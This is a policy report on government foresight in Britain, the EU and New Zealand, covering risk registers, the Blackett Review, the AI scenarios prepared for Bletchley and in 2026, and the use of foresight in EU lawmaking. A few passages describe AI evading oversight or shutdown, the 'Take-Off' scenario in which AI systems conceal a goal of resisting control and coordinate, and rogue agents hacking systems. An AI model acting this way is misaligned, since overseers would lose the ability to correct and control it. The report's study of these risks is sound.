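Day told the committee in 2013 that he had discussed his plans with "a very respected senior academic". The academic reckoned that British governments had tried to revive horizon scanning on "nine or 10 different occasions", probably since the 1950s, and that every attempt had failed. If so, governments had made a new attempt about every six years, and Day's was the tenth or eleventh.

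The remark is weak evidence for the number. Day did not name the academic, list the attempts, or explain what counted as failure. He also had a reason to repeat it, because a gloomy history would make modest results from his own programme look better.

The Central Policy Review Staff, which worked in the Cabinet Office from 1971 to 1983, was supposed to help ministers think about problems early. The Critic reports that it never had more than twenty staff, about half of them from outside the civil service. In 2003 the Cabinet Office's Strategy Unit shared responsibility for horizon scanning with the science office, according to a June talk that year, *Horizon Scanning Through Science* (King, 2003). The Cabinet Office also had a horizon-scanning team for security, which the government scrapped in 2010, according to *Civil servants have built a telescope* (Ross, 2013). In the same year the government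 disbanded a network of futures analysts that had met since 2004, because it had become unwieldy.

These cases make it plausible that central foresight bodies in Britain tend not to last, and the 2013 programme fits the pattern. They do not show that every attempt failed, because a unit can improve several decisions before a new government abolishes it, and Foresight was still running when Day repeated the remark.

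## UK government scientists on extreme risks and AI

The Government Office for Science outlasted the Cabinet Office's scanning programme and, unlike Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, has published work specifically on extreme risks. It began a review of rare disasters in 2010 and has since written two sets of scenarios about AI. Much of the advice was good, but the rest of the government adopted it slowly or was free to ignore it.

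### The Blackett Review

In spring 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded flights across Europe. The year before, the UK government had removed the risk of natural disasters disrupting air travel from its national risk assessment, although earth scientists objected, according to Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies*. A committee of MPs later complained that the Cabinet Office had not consulted the chief scientific adviser enough when drawing up the assessment.

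That autumn the government asked a panel of outside experts how to plan for "black swan events", or rare events with enormous effects (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning*, 2012). The panel had thirteen members, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Its report, the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012), made eleven recommendations.

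The panel distinguished risks by how well experts understood them. Most people would not think of a storm surge flowing over the Thames Barrier, but many experts could describe one. Experts knew about severe space weather, which can damage satellites and power grids, but understood little about it. A few risks would escape almost every expert. The panel thought that officials could identify most rare disasters by consulting a wide enough range of specialists in a structured way.

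The panel thought the main obstacle was that specialists dismiss ideas their colleagues consider too improbable. Seismologists had not thought an earthquake as large as Japan's in 2011 was possible on that part of the fault. The panel therefore suggested mixing people from different disciplines and using red teams, groups assigned to find weaknesses in a plan. It also wanted departments to improve their systems for detecting early signs of rare disasters, and to study near misses as well as disasters.

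Officials also needed to consider how dangers combine. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, rain from a tropical storm made the ash heavier, so roofs collapsed and more people died. A risk assessment that scores eruptions and storms separately would miss their combined effect.

The panel advised officials to work with behavioural scientists when communicating risks, to use language decision-makers already use, and to separate the worst case from what they expect to happen. John Beddington, then the chief scientific adviser, would tell people the chance of getting through the next five or ten years without a flood, rather than calling it a one-in-50-year event. The chance of such a flood within ten years is nearly one in five, which is higher than "one-in-50-year" suggests.

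### What entered the national risk assessment

Beddington and his successor, Mark Walport, discussed the review's results with the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in December 2020 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Beddington said the government had carried out some of the recommendations. The government reported further changes in its July 2025 update on the COVID-19 inquiry.

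| The panel's idea | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Use more outside experts | The government did so to some extent by 2020. By mid-2025 it had five standing expert groups and planned three more |
| Use probabilities where possible | Beddington thought this had happened "to some extent" |
| Study linked risks | In 2025 the Cabinet Office was testing software that shows the connections between risks |
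| Use red teams | The government planned a pilot for autumn 2025 and a permanent capability, led by the Government Office for Science, for autumn 2026 |
| List the rare, extreme events | Officials started a list ad hoc. Beddington still wanted a comprehensive one in 2020 |
| Describe risks by more than likelihood and impact | Beddington found the proposed scheme too complicated to use |

The 2025 changes closely resemble the panel's advice, but the government made them thirteen years after the review, in response to the pandemic and the inquiry. The review evidently did not convince the government that the changes were urgent, though it may have made them easier to design.

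An earlier change is also hard to attribute to the review. The UK Government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2012) records that the 2012 edition of the public risk register added severe space weather and two kinds of volcanic eruption. The panel had used space weather as an example, but the summary does not credit the review. The ash cloud would have been reason enough to add volcanoes.

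Ortwin Renn, a risk researcher, devised the scheme that Beddington rejected. It uses nine indicators, such as whether the damage is reversible, to sort risks into six classes named after figures from Greek mythology. A "Medusa" risk, for example, does little harm but frightens people. Beddington was probably right that ministers would not have used it. But the simple grid of likelihood and impact does not distinguish the most extreme disasters from other severe ones. Martin Rees, an astronomer on the Lords committee and co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, pointed out that the top impact grade covered disasters whose severity differed by a factor of at least 100.

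Eight years after the review, the unit in charge of the assessment did not regard the rarest disasters as its job. Roger Hargreaves ran that unit, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which prepared for emergencies. In the Lords committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (November 2020), he explained that the assessment covered about 130 risks and left out anything below a minimum likelihood. It was not "a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie", he said. A large meteor strike fell just outside its scope, and he thought academics were better placed to consider some of the more extreme risks.

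The assessment finished in 2019 also looked only two years ahead. Hargreaves argued that a short period lets officials describe each risk in more detail, and that most preparations can improve a lot within two years. Rees replied that protective clothing can be stored for ten years or more. If a pandemic has a 5% chance of starting each year, the chance of one is about 10% within two years and 40% within ten, so a stockpile looks much more worthwhile over ten years. Rees had the better argument for anything that takes years to build or can be stored for years.

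The first report of the UK COVID-19 inquiry, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), found Britain ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* describes how officials had prepared for a different disease.

### The chronic risks analysis

The assessment concentrated on sudden emergencies, so the government dealt with climate change and antibiotic resistance elsewhere, as long-term policy problems. In July 2025 it published its first public analysis of "chronic" risks, the medium and long-term challenges it considers most critical. The analysis covers 26 risks under seven themes, including biosecurity, geopolitics, and technology and cybersecurity.

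It is hard to tell how much of this work the Government Office for Science did. The UK government update says the office helped run the expert groups and develop the red teams, but attributes the list of chronic risks to the government as a whole.

The analysis fills a gap, since an official list now includes dangers fifteen years away. However, its stated aim is to help officials, businesses and academics understand such dangers so that they can plan. The arrangements for sudden catastrophes are stronger. Each catastrophe has a central response plan, and the Cabinet Office and the lead department jointly chair boards that can refer problems to a ministerial committee.

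### Scenarios for the Bletchley summit

The Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023 to prepare for the international AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park the following month. The paper defined frontier AI as models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The office also used the same evidence to develop five scenarios for 2030, which it later published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It consulted more than 70 experts for the two projects.

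The experts identified several abilities that would make future systems more dangerous: acting autonomously, pursuing goals, improving themselves, and evading human oversight or attempts to shut them down. They disagreed about how much danger to expect. Many thought that a threat to human existence was very unlikely and that the government should pay more attention to harms AI was already causing, such as fraud and disinformation.

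To build the scenarios, the team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones:

- how capable AI becomes
- who controls it and who can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how much people use it
- how far countries cooperate

The team then described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. It tested every outcome against the others, discarded the combinations that made no sense and kept 13. The experts voted on these to help choose the final five.

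In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In "AI Disappoints", progress slows and investors look elsewhere. The other three scenarios involve mass automation, a disorderly market full of tools for criminals, and a system so general that nobody can fully test it. The team left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. It also left out mostly pleasant futures, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

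The office admitted that it had worked quickly to meet the summit's date and might have missed some evidence. The finished report is dated January 2024, two months after the summit, and the office did not publish it until April 2025. The office later wrote that departments across government had used the scenarios and regularly asked for them. This is plausible, given how many departments were starting to work on AI, but the office does not name a policy that changed because of them, and no one seems to have traced a decision at Bletchley to the scenarios.

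### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026. It developed them with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The new set keeps the earlier uncertainties with small changes and adds a sixth, the effect of AI on jobs. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Even the lowest score for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

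| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit its autonomy, defences mostly hold, and the economy gains little |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies agree on safety standards, people still supervise most work, and the economy booms |
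| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Two American companies dominate, and unemployment rises to recession levels |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race pushes safety aside, and AI systems pursue hidden goals |

The scenarios describe the world in 2030, with a short outlook to 2040. The office wants departments to use them as a common baseline and work out what each would mean for their own policies. Suppose the Treasury plans to pay for pensions mainly from taxes on wages. That plan would work in Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs, but not in the Transformation Economy, where income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises. Officials could then look for a source of revenue that works in both.

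Take-Off describes a catastrophic risk directly. In it, AI systems acquire an unintended goal of resisting control during training and conceal it. By 2030, they have significant control over critical systems and can coordinate with one another. The office also states that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments do nothing. This is much blunter than its language in 2023.

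However, the office deliberately gives no estimate of how likely each scenario is, arguing that more data or calculation could not resolve the uncertainty. That would be a strong argument about 2060, but 2030 was less than four years away, and forecasters routinely make judgements over such periods. A minister choosing between preparing for Slow Burn and preparing for Take-Off needs at least a rough idea of the odds. In 2012, the office's own panel had recommended giving probabilities where available.

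### Can a foresight cycle keep up with AI?

The 2023 scenarios correctly anticipated that models would keep improving, that a few large companies would stay ahead, and that the safety of general systems would become harder to test. The office reviewed the five uncertainties for the new edition and decided that they still covered the main questions.

The assumptions about what AI could do became outdated much faster. The report treated it as debatable whether the best models could plan or reason. At the low end of its capability scale, AI in 2030 would still only answer requests under human supervision. By June 2026 the office was writing that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields. It cited measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of how long a person would need for the software tasks that the best models could complete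 about half the time. This rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

The largest technology companies also more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The "AI Disappoints" scenario therefore already described the world poorly when the office published it, although a slowdown before 2030 remained possible.

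The new edition started to become outdated within months. In its two slowest scenarios, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on its own. By late 2026, AI models had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, which suggests that the office set the bottom of its scale too low. These proofs do not show how soon AI will master less structured work, because mathematics suits AI unusually well in that computers can check the answers.

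The two reports are dated nearly two and a half years apart. A cycle that long can keep the list of questions current, but not the account of AI capabilities. Singapore's Centre responded to a similar problem by moving to a quarterly cycle. The British office could likewise revise its section on capabilities several times a year and leave the rest alone. Alternatively, it could look less far ahead. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), for example, assesses AI-enabled attacks only up to 2028.

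Faster updates would not settle what the government should do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026, almost three years after Bletchley and four months after the new scenarios, the government was still struggling to agree how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address. The scenarios may have improved the discussion, but they neither rank the risks nor recommend a policy, so ministers could all accept them and still disagree about what the rules should cover.

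### What the office offers now

Most of the Government Office for Science's foresight work today helps other civil servants do foresight themselves. The office trains everyone from new recruits to senior leaders and runs a monthly introductory session, after which officials can book time to discuss a project. Its network for people who work on the future meets every quarter. It also keeps a library of technology-scanning reports and is building a web application that will let civil servants search its data on emerging technologies. It can sometimes give priority projects more thorough help.

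The office also has a co-funding scheme for futures projects and a list of approved suppliers that departments can hire. Through these, the Home Office commissioned the firm SAMI Consulting to study how criminals might use quantum technology over the next ten years or more. *Looking Ahead at Quantum* (Penn, 2026) describes the results. The consultants wrote 20 scenarios, including one in which criminals decrypt old data and use it for blackmail. They also produced a timeline, a framework linking technologies to types of crime, and a short paper correcting common myths.

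Some of the findings are useful because they are unexpected. Criminals may benefit most during the transition, when old and new systems coexist, and they are more likely to exploit people with expertise than to own a quantum computer. Quantum sensors may threaten privacy sooner than many people expect. The study also has an obvious user, because the department responsible for crime asked for it. Penn, who works at the Home Office, hopes such work will inform policy and procurement but does not report a decision based on it. The study appeared only in late November 2026, so it is too early to expect one.

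No published rule obliges a department to respond to the work of the Government Office for Science. The office looks for a customer in government before it starts a Foresight project, but its criteria do not require that customer to reply or act, and they do not mention the one-year reviews of the 2000s. The office encourages policy teams to use the AI scenarios and offers to help.

Both former chief scientific advisers told the Lords committee that this freedom causes problems with funding. Walport said that the health service's daily work is treating disease, so it has little incentive to pay for equipment it hopes never to use. He asked who "holds the stick" to make departments work together, and suggested that this might be a job for ministers in the Cabinet Office. Beddington thought that past spending would prove a poor match for the risks on the register. He favoured some separate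 funding for those risks, so that a department would not have to choose between preparing for a rare disaster and paying for its everyday work.

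## Strategic foresight in the European Commission

British departments are free to ignore the government's AI scenarios. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has tried to give foresight more influence on policy by including it in the guidance that officials follow when they prepare laws. The Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers then amend and adopt. Foresight at the drafting stage could therefore influence laws that apply to 450 million people. The Commission also publishes foresight reports, which are supposed to help it choose what to work on.

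### Who does the work

The European Commission's *Strategic foresight* describes foresight work divided between two departments, whereas Singapore has a single unit. The Secretariat-General, which serves the Commission's president, coordinates the work, and the Joint Research Centre, the in-house science service, supplies the methods and much of the research. A Strategic Foresight Network links them to all the other departments.

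Some departments also run their own exercises. The environment department has a system called FORENV for spotting emerging environmental issues, and other projects have examined fishing up to 2050 and what new technologies could mean for internal security. The Commission's main reports sometimes draw on this work. The 2025 report, for example, cites the internal security project when it warns that criminals could disrupt supplies of raw materials by smuggling them.

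The Commission works with the other EU institutions through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), which publishes horizon scans and, before each new five-year political term, a report on global trends. The latest trends report, from 2024, looks ahead to 2040.

National governments have a separate network, for which each member state names a "Minister for the Future". The ministers meet informally at least once a year, and senior officials meet at least twice. The network matters because national governments run most of Europe's hospitals, police forces and emergency services, so a warning from Brussels often needs a risk owner in a national government. But the ministers' informal meetings cannot oblige any government to take on that role.

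Foresight seems to have lost some political rank. In 2022 the Commission had a vice-president for interinstitutional relations and foresight. According to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2022* (2023), the same vice-president regularly received reports from the Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's studies of proposed laws and could therefore see whether officials were using foresight. Foresight now belongs to Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, who presented the 2025 report (Table.Media, *Strategic Forsight*, 2025). A different commissioner is responsible for the lawmaking rules. Titles are weak evidence of influence, and the Secretariat-General still coordinates foresight centrally, but the old arrangement made it easier for one person to insist that officials use foresight in lawmaking.

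### The annual reports

The Commission published its first Strategic Foresight Report in September 2020. It drew lessons from the first months of COVID-19 and examined the EU's resilience in four areas: social and economic, geopolitical, green, and digital. The 2021 report covered the EU's "capacity and freedom to act" up to 2050. The 2022 report examined where the green and digital transitions help each other and where they conflict, and the 2023 report covered social and economic obstacles to sustainability. The 2021, 2022 and 2023 reports each ended with ten areas for action.

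The Commission published no foresight report in 2024, when its term was ending and Europeans elected a new Parliament. The break is understandable, but foresight might be most useful in such a year, because a new Commission is choosing its priorities. The ESPAS report on global trends partly filled the gap.

The series resumed on 9 September 2025 with the European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), subtitled "Resilience 2.0". The Commission argues that the EU should anticipate events, prepare for several possible futures and change its policies before a shock forces it to, and that it can no longer treat each crisis as a turning point and react afterwards. The report sets out a vision of a resilient EU in 2040, based on security, democratic values and well-being, and proposes eight areas for action, including technology, education and fairness between generations.

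The report contains little foresight in the strict sense. The Commission writes that "many divergent scenarios are plausible" but does not develop any of them. Instead, it describes current trends, one desirable future and some steps towards that future. The main exceptions are four short boxes based on the ESPAS horizon scans. They cover new alliances that might control raw materials as OPEC controls oil, the lack of international rules for solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), little-known ecosystems deep in the ocean and underground, and the political use of data from people's nervous systems.

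These boxes are the most original part of the report, but only some of them affect its proposals. The Commission later recommends caution and international cooperation on geoengineering and deep-sea exploration. It does not return to neural data, although the box raises the possibility of extending privacy rights to cover it. A weak signal identified in a report can therefore be missing from that report's own list of actions.

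The Commission calls the 2025 report "transitional" and promises that later editions will use the full range of foresight methods, including alternative scenarios. The next report was to be about the future of the EU in a changing world. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU policy, records that the Commission invited evidence for it between 11 December 2025 and 22 January 2026. At the start of December 2026, the Commission's foresight page still listed no 2026 report.

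The delay matters because the reports are supposed to influence what the Commission does next. EUbusiness' *First annual Strategic Foresight Report* (2020) carried the Commission's explanation that the reports would inform the president's annual State of the Union speech and the work programme, which lists the laws and other initiatives planned for the coming year. Training slides from EIPA, an institute that teaches public officials about the EU, describe the same use of the reports. But the Commission adopted its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) on 4 November, and the 2026 foresight report had not appeared by then. Officials may have used drafts internally, but nobody outside can check that, and the Parliament and the public had no new scenarios to compare the programme with.

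### Leading policy or following it

The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, thinks the Commission's 2025 report stays too close to the EU's current political course. In its formal opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), the Committee asks the Commission to consider radical disruptions and scenarios that differ sharply from one another. It also wants separate chapters on climate, biodiversity and pollution, each with short-, medium- and long-term scenarios, and stress-tested studies of labour migration.

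The European Economic and Social Committee has its own interest here, since it describes itself as uniquely placed to detect weak signals and asks for a permanent role in passing them to the Commission. Its main criticism is still fair, as the report itself shows. The Commission says the report builds on its own recent strategies and the studies that informed them, including Mario Draghi's on competitiveness and Sauli Niinistö's on preparedness. Many of the proposals repeat existing plans, such as a union for savings and investments, simpler rules for small businesses and very large computing centres for AI. The proposed framework on intergenerational fairness falls within a subject that was already in the responsible commissioner's title.

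The Commission's answer, in effect, is that a transitional report should not be judged as a full foresight exercise. That is a reasonable defence of one edition, but the form of the reports is a more lasting problem. Each Strategic Foresight Report is an official communication from the Commission to the Parliament and the Council, whereas the British flooding study was explicitly not government policy. The Commission can hardly publish, as its own position, a scenario in which its main policies fail. Studies by the Joint Research Centre or ESPAS can explore such scenarios more freely, but they have less political influence.

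The EU's reliance on other countries for essential goods, known as strategic dependency, is a good test of whether foresight led policy. The Commission's foresight work addressed the subject early, with a 2021 study of how the EU could secure its "open strategic autonomy" up to 2040 and beyond. That year's annual report covered similar topics. EU policy has since moved a long way in this direction. The 2027 work programme announces a European Corporation on Critical Raw Materials, the kind of concrete result foresight units hope for.

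The EU was worried about raw materials before it published any Strategic Foresight Reports. It had identified 14 critical raw materials by 2011, nine years before the first report, and had 34 on the list by 2023. The 2025 report attributes the wider drive for autonomy to recent crises, and the EU had also seen Russia use energy supplies as a weapon. The work programme's announcement of the new corporation refers to the end of cheap imports and open trade and does not mention foresight. The foresight work probably influenced the policy indirectly, by helping officials see separate shortages as one problem, but there is no good evidence that it started the policy or that the corporation would not exist without it.

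A second test is the Commission's dashboard of indicators for "sustainable and inclusive well-being", a subject close to the theme of the 2023 report. In 2025 the Commission called the dashboard mature enough to use in evaluating policies and deciding on investments and reforms, which implies that it had mostly not been used this way yet. The dashboard will change policy only if someone has to respond when an indicator is poor.

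The Commission's examples of the EU's resilience are the joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines, the search for new gas suppliers and the use of rescEU, a shared reserve of emergency equipment, against wildfires. It presents all three as measures the EU introduced or strengthened because it had learned from crises, much as Singapore learned from SARS.

### How foresight is meant to enter a law

Before the Commission proposes an important law, its officials normally write an impact assessment. They define the problem, describe the baseline (what would happen without a new law), and compare the likely effects of several options. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then reviews the draft. The Commission's "better regulation" guidelines and toolbox explain how to do each step.

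The Commission added foresight to these rules in a reform it announced in 2021. Verfassungsblog (2026) links the change to the pandemic. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the purpose was to give impact assessments a longer horizon, though the most prominent part of the reform was the idea that each new burden on business should be offset by removing an old one. The toolbox now has a chapter on foresight, and another on research and innovation that also recommends horizon scanning. In *What is the role of foresight in impact assessment?*, Radaelli and Taffoni (2022) thought the approach suited the period well because the EU's recovery and climate programmes were already about the future.

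Suppose the Commission is considering how to prevent shortages of antibiotics. It could require hospitals to sign contracts with several foreign suppliers, or it could pay for stockpiles in Europe. If officials assume that trade will continue much as it does now, the contracts look better because they are cheaper. Officials who use foresight would also test both options in a future where exporting countries ban sales during an epidemic, in which case the contracts would fail but hospitals could still draw on the stockpiles. Even if such a ban is unlikely, it can affect the choice because the damage could be very large.

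Foresight can also help after a law is in force. When officials evaluate a law, they ask whether it is still relevant, and a horizon scan may show that a new technology is about to make it obsolete.

This arrangement has a clear advantage over sending reports to departments that may not read them. Officials already have to write the assessment, and they need evidence for it. A Board then checks the draft and can give it a negative opinion.

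### How often officials use it

Anghel (2024), of the European Parliament's research service, studied 63 impact assessments from January 2020 to December 2023. Dedicated foresight studies supported nine of them (about 14%). The Joint Research Centre carried out most of these studies, and outside contractors did two. The number of assessments that included some foresight was rising, but departments differed greatly in their methods and in how clearly they explained them.

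The largest count of foresight use in impact assessments comes from Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission's research department. They used AI to help analyse 219 assessments from 2020 to 2025. They searched for foresight, horizon scanning, scenarios and megatrends (large, slow global changes such as ageing), and scored whether each assessment merely mentioned the future or used foresight to make analytical choices. They found explicit references in 66 assessments (30%), but only 15–20% (roughly 33 to 44) used ideas from foresight to shape the baseline or the options.

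The two studies measured different things in different samples, so their figures do not show a trend. A text search can miss foresight that influenced officials without appearing in the document, but it is more likely to overstate foresight's influence, because adding a citation takes little effort. The uses of foresight vary widely in the examples that Renda and colleagues describe.

| Subject of the proposed law | How the impact assessment used foresight |
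|---|---|
| Blood, tissues and cells for medical use | Cited a scan by the European Medicines Agency that found more therapies falling between legal categories |
| Industrial emissions | Promised guidance on horizon scanning at a later date |
| Information for retail investors | Took a figure for green investment needs from the 2023 foresight report |
| Working conditions of trainees | Cited the 2023 report to argue that existing pressures would continue |
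| Consular protection abroad | Used foresight studies to argue that more travellers would need help because of wars, disasters and epidemics |
| Vehicle safety inspections | Built megatrends from the 2022 report into the baseline |

Officials learn little from the first four that they could not learn from ordinary research. The investment figure, for instance, appeared in a foresight report but has nothing to do with exploring different futures. The consular case is better because the foresight studies helped explain why the problem would grow.

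The transport department uses foresight more regularly than most. It refers to megatrends in assessments on river traffic, passenger rights and vehicle inspections, and usually discusses the future where it considers how likely a problem is to persist. Its assessments on vehicle inspections and on the size and weight of lorries both state that "the analysis incorporates throughout all its dimensions relevant foresight tools". Officials probably copied this from a standard paragraph, so readers should look for the scenarios before believing it.

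Even when officials do it well, adding megatrends to a baseline makes the projection longer and better informed but still produces only one expected future. In the antibiotics example, officials could include an ageing population and rising demand for medicine and still assume that trade stays open. Renda and colleagues recommend that the Commission test laws in several scenarios and use backcasting to work out which policies a desired future would require. More radically, they propose that it stop repeating the exercise for every law and instead produce regular reports on whole sectors, with scenarios that all departments could share.

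That second idea makes sense because foresight studies take time and money. A team drafting a law on lorries cannot reasonably be expected to develop its own scenarios for world trade. Anghel similarly argues for dedicated studies when foresight would add something to the subject, rather than a token paragraph each time. She says the Regulatory Scrutiny Board wants officials to use foresight consistently and include it when they define the problem and design the options.

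Guidance may be too weak a tool. Officials do not have to follow the official toolbox's chapter on research and innovation, and Renda and colleagues found that only one of the 219 assessments, the one for the EU's AI Act, explicitly referred to it. The chapter could still have influenced officials who did not cite it.

### Laws that escape the process

Foresight done as part of an impact assessment cannot influence a law proposed without one. Since 2024 the Commission has often used urgent procedures, including for packages that simplify existing rules, and some of those proposals had no full assessment. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended changes to how the Commission gathers evidence for urgent proposals.

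The Commission responded on 28 April 2026 with *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, which promises impact assessments for more proposals and wider scrutiny by the Board. Urgent proposals with large effects should have an assessment where feasible. In the most extreme cases, officials can publish a shorter analysis up to three months after the Commission adopts the proposal. That analysis must define the problem, explain the chosen approach and cover the main impacts, including costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals, but it does not have to consider alternative futures.

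This exception matters for catastrophic risks because emergency laws are the proposals most likely to qualify for the shorter analysis. Governments tend to write them during or just after a disaster, when people are preoccupied with the latest crisis and foresight could provide a useful check. A country or union that wants foresight to influence emergency law would therefore need to prepare scenarios, and perhaps some draft measures, beforehand.

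The main text of the 2026 communication does not use the word "foresight". The Commission writes instead that rules should "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations", which could mean much the same thing but is easier to satisfy by adding a single sentence. The communication neither repeats nor withdraws the 2021 commitment. The Commission is to revise the detailed guidelines and toolbox to match, so the chapter on foresight could be kept, shortened or removed.

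Under the new approach, more impact assessments would give officials more occasions to use foresight, but other changes could discourage it. The Commission wants the assessments to be shorter, to concentrate on a few key impacts identified at the start, and to feature figures and statistics prominently. Officials can quantify the paperwork a law creates much more easily than its value in an unlikely disaster. If a severe risk is not on the initial list of key impacts, the rest of the assessment will probably not mention it.

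The communication also encourages regular reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. These are sensible ways to deal with an uncertain future because they do not depend on anyone predicting it correctly. They suit rules that may become outdated, but they are riskier for protection against rare disasters, since lawmakers may see little reason to renew a stockpile that nobody has needed for ten years.

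The Commission does not control several of the steps between warning and action. The Parliament and the Council may heavily amend even a law based on excellent foresight, and the Commission complains that they do not assess the effects of their amendments. The Parliament used to do so occasionally but has stopped, and the Council never has. Member states then have to put many EU laws into national law, and they are often late. In 2025 the Commission opened 370 legal procedures against governments that had missed the deadlines for 36 directives.

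### Severe risks

The EU has recently given foresight a larger role in its emergency planning. In 2024 Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, advised it to prepare for crises across civilian and military life, and the Commission turned much of his advice into the Preparedness Union Strategy of 2025. The Commission describes preparedness as the ability to anticipate, prevent, withstand and respond to threats. According to the summary of the strategy, the EU must look beyond immediate dangers to "unfamiliar or even hard-to-imagine longer-term scenarios". The strategy calls for stronger foresight and early warning, drawing partly on information from the EU's satellites.

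The 2025 foresight report meets this ambitious standard only in part. It is fairly direct about AI. The Commission warns that AI could give ordinary people capabilities that once belonged to governments and experts, including advanced biological weapons, and calls for urgent thought about "various scenarios, including the extremes". The Commission wants the EU to assess and reduce the risk that the most advanced models will be misused, malfunction or pursue the wrong goals, and it mentions superintelligence as a technology that requires precaution. It also warns that warming could push ice sheets, coral reefs and Atlantic currents past points of no return.

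Other catastrophes get much less attention. The report does not discuss nuclear war. Its review of long-term health problems covers care for the elderly, loneliness, mental illness and chronic disease. It mentions future pandemics only in passing, as something that climate policy can help contain, although the first report in the series was about the lessons of COVID-19. The report also does not cite *Risks on the horizon*, a study of future risks that the Commission's own Joint Research Centre published the year before.

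The report also gives no odds for any of these dangers, names no risk owner and sets no deadline for reducing them. Most of its proposals are addressed to "the EU" or to "the EU and its Member States", which could mean any of several institutions and 27 governments. Events in AI have since moved faster than the foresight cycle. By November 2026 the Commission's work programme listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among things Europe had already witnessed, but the scenarios promised for that year had still not been published.

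The clearest test so far is the proposal to reform the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries help one another in disasters. The reform also covers preparation for health emergencies, so it is as close to catastrophic risk as EU law usually gets. Renda and colleagues found that the Commission repeatedly calls for more EU foresight in its impact assessment but does not base its own analysis on foresight. The Commission used studies of future wars and epidemics more visibly in its case for helping stranded travellers than in its case for this reform.

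The Preparedness Union Strategy also includes plans for an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats, which could supply the ranking of dangers that the foresight reports lack. If the assessment covers only the next few years, as Britain's did in 2019, it will leave out the hard-to-imagine scenarios that the strategy is supposed to address. It will also need to assign responsibility for each risk, which is harder for the EU than for a single country because the Commission can identify a gap in hospital capacity or emergency supplies, but national governments control most of the hospitals and much of the money.

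## Why some units changed policy and others did not

Outsiders mostly study the foresight units that lasted, so comparing only Singapore, London and Brussels would leave out some of the most useful failures. New Zealand abolished its Commission for the Future in 1982, and the United States abolished its Strategic Futures Group in 2025. Canada's Policy Horizons has outlasted several prime ministers. A good explanation of why foresight changes policy should also account for these three units.

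### New Zealand's Commission for the Future

New Zealand's parliament created the Commission for the Future in 1977, together with a Planning Council that dealt with the medium term. The Commission had a clearer legal basis than most foresight units. The Planning Act required it to study the country's long-term possibilities, especially in science and technology, report to a minister, inform MPs and encourage public discussion (Menzies 2018, *A Partial History of Futures Thinking in New Zealand*).

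The NZ Herald credits it with anticipating fast internet networks, flat-screen televisions and pocket telephones with video screens. It also wrote unusually directly about catastrophes. Its "Future Contingencies" series covered natural, societal, economic and nuclear disaster, according to the McGuinness Institute (2019), a New Zealand think tank.

By April 1981 the Commission was in trouble. Riddell reported in *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.'s future* that its critics found its work vague and full of jargon, while the government wanted concrete options. The chief executive, Dick Ryan, had also resigned to stand for parliament for a rival party and had criticised the country's direction. Riddell thought the government was unlikely to forgive the criticism, even if it could forgive his politics.

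A year later the remaining staff were leaving. George Preddey, who had written the Commission's latest report, on nuclear war, received three months' notice, according to *Commission will continue to function* (The Press, 1982). Only parliament could formally abolish the Commission, so it continued to exist on paper, but its legal status did not stop the government from getting rid of its staff.

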